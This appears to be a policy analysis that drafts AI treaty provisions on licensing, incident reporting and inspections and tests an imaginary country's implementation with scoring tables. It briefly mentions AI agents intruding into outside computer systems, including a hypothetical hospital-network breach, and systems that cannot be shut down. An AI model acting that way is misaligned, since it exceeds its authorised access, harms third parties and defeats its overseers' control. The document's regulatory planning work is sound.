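The following drafts are for an imaginary treaty, and each country would have to adapt them. The first requires a licence for large training runs.

> No company may start or continue a training run above the notified amount of computation without a licence. Later training of the same model counts towards this amount. The authority must decide within 30 days. It may suspend a run for up to 14 days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger.

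The authority needs the power to refuse a licence, and its jurisdiction should cover runs that its country's companies carry out abroad. Copying Article VII would leave those companies out, because its rule on conduct abroad covers only "natural persons" (human beings). A company that rented a foreign data centre might escape liability even though its engineers could be held liable.

An American developer would probably argue that code is speech and that a licence is censorship in advance. In cases about encryption software, US appeals courts have accepted that the constitution can protect source code. The government's best answer is that it is regulating the use of very large computers, regardless of the resulting model's output. A judge might still ask why a duty to notify would not be enough. In Europe, the argument would be about proportionality, and the government would have to show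 that a milder rule would not work.

The application should state the amount of computation, the location and the planned safety tests, but omit code and training data to protect trade secrets. If officials need to see the code, they can read it on the company's premises.

The second draft is about incidents.

> A developer must report unauthorised access by its AI system to an outside computer system within 72 hours of discovering it. The authority must warn the government of the affected country within a further 24 hours, and may disclose to that government the facts it needs to respond.

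The last clause makes it legal for officials to share confidential details abroad. Regulations could also require a weekly review of agents' connections, which would have revealed the Australian intrusion sooner.

The US constitution gives a company's employees a right to silence, though not the company itself, so the law could bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Reports should also stay confidential, because a duty to publish them would invite a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report publicly on how they define and moderate harmful content.

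The US Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so Congress might not be able to make California's emergency office forward the reports it receives. Requiring companies to report directly to the federal government would be simpler.

To protect trade secrets, the authority could exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and require foreign recipients to use them only to deal with the incident. Article VII similarly allows members to use confidential OPCW information only for purposes connected with the convention.

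The third draft would admit inspectors.

> An accredited inspector, accompanied by an officer of the authority, may enter a declared data centre on 24 hours' notice, count the chips and examine records of their use. If the operator refuses entry, the authority must apply for a warrant the same day.

Inspectors would also need visas, legal immunity for their official work, and the right to bring equipment. In the United States, a site's owner would probably challenge an inspection as an unreasonable search. Routine inspections on a neutral schedule should survive that challenge, as they do for chemical plants. Inspections of undeclared sites are harder to defend, since the evidence may come from an intelligence agency that won't reveal its source. The law would have to name judges with clearance to read secret evidence, as the United States already does for foreign surveillance. These judges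 would have to be available even at night, because a big enough site could finish a forbidden training run in under three days, before a week of legal argument was over.

Chemical plants protect their secrets through "managed access", which lets them cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. A data centre could do the same and analyse its records on a machine that never leaves the building, so inspectors would take away only the result. This would require them to trust the machine, but a sealed copy of the records, which neither side could open alone, would allow a second check if inspectors had doubts.

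### A generic licensing law and a draft treaty

Many countries would struggle to draft such provisions themselves. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn lists for discussion a draft resolution asking the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of more than 180 national parliaments, to form a committee with AGI experts. The committee would write generic national legislation for licensing the development and use of AGI. It was only an idea at that point, and Glenn mentions no decision by the IPU in the slides.

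There are good precedents for giving countries model laws and help with drafting. More than 90 countries have based their arbitration laws on a 1985 UN model law, changing it where they wished. For chemical weapons, OPCW staff review draft laws on request, and VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains to governments what their legislation must cover.

But countries seldom fail to legislate for lack of a draft. Of the 27 countries that had reported no chemical weapons law by July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they were working on a draft, and some drafts had been stuck for years. A generic AGI law would save drafters perhaps a few months, but it would not get a parliament with other priorities to pass the law. The US Congress also left the IPU in the 1990s, so the legislature of the country with the most frontier developers would not take part.

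The model law would be most useful in two versions. The short version, for countries without a frontier developer, would cover declarations of large data centres, incident warnings and a contact office. The long version would add licensing, which should depend on computation and specific capabilities rather than on the term "AGI".

Glenn also lists a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, which he describes as led by José Jaime Villalobos at the Future of Life Institute, but no text appears to be public. The institute had earlier recommended a $15,000 grant to Villalobos for research on what an ideal treaty might look like, according to its *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence*. The first step was to compare existing bans and limits on dangerous activities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *José Jaime Villalobos* describes a forthcoming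 book that draws legal principles for AI from other treaties.

A ban on "misaligned" AGI would be difficult to turn into a criminal offence. Nobody can yet test reliably for misalignment, so a prosecutor might be unable to prove the crime until a disaster had happened. National law would do better to prohibit training or releasing a system without completing specified tests.

### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

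A compute threshold in the main text of a treaty could be out of date before every member had ratified it. A treaty can avoid this by putting the number in an annex that is easier to amend, as the Chicago Convention does with its aviation standards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this kind of amendment power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause of this kind for its lists of chemicals. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the strictest list. The change became binding on every member in June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified them.

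National laws took much longer to catch up. By July 2025, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in national law for only 82 of its 193 members. Another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. In the group that includes western Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia, 21 of 29 members had finished, compared with 13 of 52 in Africa.

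When a treaty's list changes, the work of updating national law depends on how that law refers to the list. Some countries copied the list into an act, which their parliaments have to amend each time the list changes. Others put it in regulations or in a national control list, which ministers can usually change. A law that refers directly to the treaty's list "as amended" can avoid this work altogether.

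The objection is that such wording lets officials, some of them foreign, make law. A parliament in Kenya or Brazil that adopted the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues "as amended" might be letting the US and Chinese governments decide what its companies may do, with prison as a penalty for violations. The delegates who vote on an annex are usually unelected, and their meetings get little press attention.

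A US federal appeals court took this objection seriously in 2006. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its members make some decisions without a new treaty. The court refused to enforce one of these decisions, on exemptions for a pesticide, as law, partly because Congress might not be allowed to give an international body such power. Congress had handled a related problem better in 1990, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the protocol's schedule became faster. Under that law, an American agency makes the rule and American courts can review it.

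The EU's AI Act offers another compromise. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold itself, but the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months. Congress could not copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an agency's decision by its own vote. To block a change, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

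A statute can also limit how far officials may go. Parliament could let the authority adopt any treaty threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve changes outside that range for itself. If training efficiency kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and the authority cut the threshold to a third each year to keep pace, it would move from the top of the range to the bottom in just over two years. Parliament would then have to vote about every two years, which seems reasonable for a power this large.

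Sometimes the authority would have to go outside the range at once, for example after a developer found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. British law has a procedure for such cases, which ministers used heavily during the Covid pandemic. The new rule takes effect immediately but lapses, typically after 28 or 40 days, unless Parliament approves it.

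## Testing one country's plan for consistency

A country can pass every law a treaty requires and still fail to handle its first incident outside working hours. A reviewer therefore has to read the laws and then find out whether anyone can carry them out. The UN Security Council and the World Health Organization (WHO) each have a tool for part of this review.

### The Resolution 1540 matrix

In 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A committee of the Council keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, with fields for the measures the resolution requires. Its experts fill in the fields, mainly from the country's own reports. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains the four possible entries:

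- "X" means the country has taken a relevant step or cited a relevant law.
- "?" means the laws it cited may be incomplete or beside the point.
- "NA" means the duty doesn't apply, because the country has stated in a legally binding text that it has no such materials or facilities.
- A blank means the committee has too little information.

The matrices are good at showing where laws are missing. By 2022 the committee had recorded 61 per cent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons, according to the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit (BWC ISU, 2022).

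The 1540 Committee warns that an X in a country's matrix does not mean the country has met its obligation in full, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A country could get an X for an export law it does not enforce. The country also comments on its matrix before the committee approves it, and can refuse to have it published. A blank may mean that the country has no relevant law or that it has not reported one.

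### WHO's Joint External Evaluation

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) covers a country's capacity as well as its laws. The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. Countries used to assess themselves, and many probably overstated what they could do. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, WHO introduced the JEE, in which a country scores itself, a team of foreign experts visits to check, and the two sides agree on each score.

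The current edition, WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), covers 19 areas, from laboratories to border health, and scores each indicator from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity |
| 2 | Some of it exists and the rest is under development |
| 3 | In place, but without secure funding |
| 4 | In place and funded for a few years |
| 5 | Fully working, and the country helps others |

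A country moves up a level only when it meets every condition of that level and the ones below. This rule is sensible because it stops a well-written plan from making up for a lack of research capacity. Countries must also support their answers with documents.

The evaluation is voluntary, though, and WHO recommends repeating it only every four or five years. In its general description of the scale, WHO mentions tests and exercises only at level 5, so a country might score 4 for an emergency system it had never tried.

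### Whether high scores predicted performance in COVID-19

In 2016 the United States scored 82 per cent on the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and Bangladesh scored 46 per cent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* that the United States later had four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as Bangladesh. The comparison is unfair, because Americans are older on average and more of them had other illnesses. Bangladesh may also have left more of its COVID-19 deaths uncounted.

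Larger studies that adjust for such differences have still found little link between preparedness ratings and outcomes. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021, using estimates that correct for uncounted infections and deaths and adjusting for factors such as age, income and climate. Neither the JEE nor the Global Health Security Index, an independent rating first published in 2019, had a meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust had a clearer link. If that link is causal, infections worldwide might have been 40 per cent lower had people everywhere trusted one another at least as much as Danes do.

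Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied 91 countries in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*. Countries with higher Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores had fewer deaths from ordinary infectious diseases in 2019, but not fewer from COVID-19. Three months into the pandemic, they had recorded more COVID-19 deaths. Jain and colleagues suggest that the JEE mostly measures whether policies and systems exist, and to a lesser extent how good they are or how fast they can expand.

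The best contrary evidence accounts for how completely countries count deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) reports that countries had recorded about 39 per cent of the world's COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. The high-income region had recorded 75 per cent of its deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa 9 per cent. A well-prepared country can therefore look worse because it records more of its deaths. After correcting for undercounting and age, Ledesma and colleagues found that a Global Health Security score 10 per cent higher was associated with a death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days.

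Undercounting can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues corrected for it with estimates from the same institute. But they used the 2019 edition of the index, while the main analysis by Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition. Its compilers scored countries after the pandemic had begun, so they may have given credit for what countries built in response. Wealth is another possible explanation. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 59 countries, that higher scores on the 2021 index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone.

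The scores seem useful as lists of things to fix but poor as forecasts. An AI score would probably be a worse forecast, since nobody has yet managed an AGI emergency. If the pattern Jain and colleagues found holds for AI, the score might indicate how a country would handle a familiar kind of AI-assisted hack, but not a system that nobody can shut down. The counting problem would also apply, since a country that reports twenty AI incidents may be safer than a neighbour that reports none.

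### An imaginary middle power

Suppose a country called Arden has two large data centres and one AI developer, whose biggest model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Schwab and colleagues would still count Arden as a middle power, because that model is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They treat France and Canada the same way, although Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there. Arden's developer sells its model in the EU, and Arden has no licensing law.

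Suppose also that Arden has joined a hypothetical international agreement that requires each member to define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, license their training, collect and pass on incident reports, admit inspectors, be able to halt a training run, and staff a contact point at all hours.

A reviewer gives each duty two scores, one for the law and one for tested capacity. As in the WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a score of 2 requires the country to meet every condition.

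| Score | Law | Tested capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No binding text | Nobody has tried it, or it failed |
| 1 | Binding but incomplete | It worked late or only in part |
| 2 | Binding, complete and in force | It fully worked in an unannounced test in the past year |

With six duties, the maximum score is 12 for law and 12 for capacity, or 24 in total. The reviewer spends a week reading Arden's laws and another week testing its officials.

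| Duty | What the law provides | Law | What happened in the test | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The agreement's definition, with 10²⁶ FLOP written into the act | 2 | Officials worked out the developer's computation correctly, but only from the company's own figures | 1 |
| Licensing | Nothing | 0 | No office could accept an application | 0 |
| Incident reports | Developers have 72 hours to report, and the authority 24 hours to warn other countries | 2 | A report sent at 6 pm on Friday produced a warning at 4 pm on Monday | 1 |
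| Inspection | Entry on 24 hours' notice to any site with more than 1,000 advanced chips | 2 | Nobody at the authority could read the data centre's records | 0 |
| Emergency powers | A minister can halt a run for 14 days | 2 | The minister was on a flight and nobody else could sign | 0 |
| Contact point | An office on duty at all hours | 2 | The listed number belonged to an official who had left | 0 |
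| **Total** | | **10** | | **2** |

Arden scores 10 out of 12 on paper but 2 in practice. Its warning to other countries took 70 hours instead of 24.

The combined score of 12 out of 24 is almost useless, because a country that scored 1 for everything would also get 12, even though, unlike Arden, it could answer the telephone. Reviewers should publish both columns. As in an AI audit modelled on ICAO's, they should also fail any country that scores 0 on an essential duty, which here means contacts or emergency powers. If a data centre had refused to take part in the test, the reviewer would have needed to write "unknown" for inspection and give Arden's capacity as a range from 2 to 4.

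The data centres make it hard for Arden to argue that the agreement's licensing duty doesn't apply, even though its developer is below the threshold. If each centre has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a foreign company could rent one centre and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

Even the 10 for law is too high. Arden's incident duties and halting power apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP, so they don't cover the one company in the country that trains large models. Arden hasn't broken any rule, because it copied the agreement's threshold. But the EU's AI Office has a right to the developer's test results and incident reports, while Arden's own government does not.

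Some of the repairs are easy. The authority can replace the disconnected telephone number in a day, and the minister can name a deputy in a one-page letter. A weekend rota takes longer because it needs more staff. If new tests went well after these repairs, Arden would gain two points for contacts, two for emergency powers and one for incident reports. That would raise its capacity score from 2 to 7 without a new law.

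### When the threshold falls

Before Arden makes any of these repairs, the members of the agreement lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The change binds Arden 180 days after it receives notice, the same period as for the chemical weapons lists. Assume that Arden starts work on the day of the notice and that:

- an act of parliament takes 12 months from first draft to taking effect
- a minister's regulation takes three months
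- the authority can change its own forms and instructions in two weeks
- hiring and training staff takes six months

These are fairly optimistic figures, given how long the United States took over its chemical weapons rules.

Arden's law score immediately drops from 10 to 7. The law's definition, incident duties and halting power still apply above 10²⁶ FLOP but no longer cover anything between the two thresholds, so each falls from 2 to 1. Inspection stays at 2 because that duty depends on the number of chips at a site.

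| Duty | What has to change | Who can change it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The number in the act | Parliament | 12 months |
| Licensing | A new act, then regulations on applications and fees | Parliament, then a minister | 15 months |
| Incident reports | The legal duty changes with the definition; the authority needs a weekend rota | Parliament; the authority | 12 months; 6 months |
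| Inspection | No change in the law; the authority needs inspectors | The authority, if the finance ministry pays | 6 months |
| Emergency powers | The legal power changes with the definition; the minister needs a deputy | Parliament; the minister | 12 months; 1 day |
| Contact point | No change in the law; the authority needs a working number | The authority | 1 day |

The new threshold binds Arden after about six months, but the developer won't need a licence until month 15. One data centre could train a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in about 17 days, so it could train fifteen of them in the nine months in between.

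If the act had let a minister set the number by regulation, Arden would have had its new definition three months early. The incident duties and the halting power would have changed with it, but the licence would still have been late.

Meanwhile, the government could ask its developer for copies of everything the company sends to the EU's AI Office. The company already has those papers, so this might take a week. But it could refuse, and the papers might not cover models it uses only internally.

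If Arden passed the new act and did nothing else, it would score 12 out of 12 for law, but its capacity score would still be 2.

### When a major power leaves

Suppose no threshold has changed, but a major power with several frontier developers gives notice that it will leave the agreement in four months. The agreement continues, and Arden's duties to the other members stay the same.

The urgent problem is in Arden's secrecy rules. Its act lets officials send confidential incident details to "parties to the agreement", and the departing country will stop being a party in four months. If an agent from Arden's developer then got into a hospital network in that country, Arden's officials could not lawfully tell the country's government which model was involved. Only parliament can change the wording, which takes 12 months, so the gap would last eight months. If the act had referred to a list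 kept by a minister, a regulation could have fixed the problem a month before the country left.

Arden will also stop receiving warnings from the country most likely to have something to warn about. Its foreign ministry could negotiate a separate arrangement for warnings, but if that took six months, Arden would go without guaranteed warnings for two months. The ministry should start negotiating on the day of the notice rather than wait to see whether the country changes its mind.

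The licensing bill, which parliament still has to pass, now needs to cover training that Arden's companies do abroad. Otherwise the developer could rent chips in the departing country and avoid the licence. Adding this to the draft takes almost no time, but amending the law later would take another 12 months. The authority also has to cancel the accreditation of any inspectors the departing country supplied, which takes two weeks.

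The definitions, the contact point and the text of the emergency powers need no change, although a minister will find it harder to halt Arden's only developer when foreign rivals face no limits.

Arden's score also stays at 10 for law and 2 for capacity after the withdrawal, because the matrix compares the plan only with the agreement. A reviewer should therefore note beside each duty which other countries it depends on. The departing power would have been at the top of the list for incident warnings.

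### Signs that a plan is failing

An outsider without the time or permission for a full review can still look for a few signs of failure.

Late reports are the easiest to spot. Countries' first reports under Resolution 1540 were due by 28 October 2004. Only 59 of 192 countries met the deadline, and 24 had still not reported by April 2011, according to the International Peace Institute (2012). Eight had still not reported by August 2025, according to a United Nations meeting record. A report that arrives a month late may just be thorough, but if it is a year late, probably nobody has the job of writing it. It is also suspicious if a country with an active developer files no incident reports at all, because the UK's testers often caught agents misbehaving.

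Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an authority has any staff. Four in five of the government bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so a telecoms or data protection office may have taken on AI duties without hiring anyone to do them. A reviewer can ask how many people spent most of last month on those duties, and how many of the authority's posts are vacant. International bodies have staff shortages too. At the August 2025 meeting, the Security Council heard that the 1540 Committee needed to fill vacancies in its group of experts.

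Until someone has used a list of contacts, there is little evidence that it works. By March 2026, 157 countries had named a contact point for Resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the UN Security Council. But the training course for Latin American and Caribbean contacts in December 2025 was the region's first since 2016, and many officials change jobs in that time. For AI incidents, a reviewer should call the listed number at three in the morning, ask for a decision that only a senior official can make, and time the answer.

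Exemptions that cover the main developer can do more damage than any of these, and they may look reasonable in the text. Arden's came from a threshold it had copied from the agreement. In other countries, the main developer may be exempt because the act excludes research, defence work or companies with low revenue. A reviewer can find such exemptions by checking whether each duty in the act applies to the company that trained the largest model ever trained in the country.
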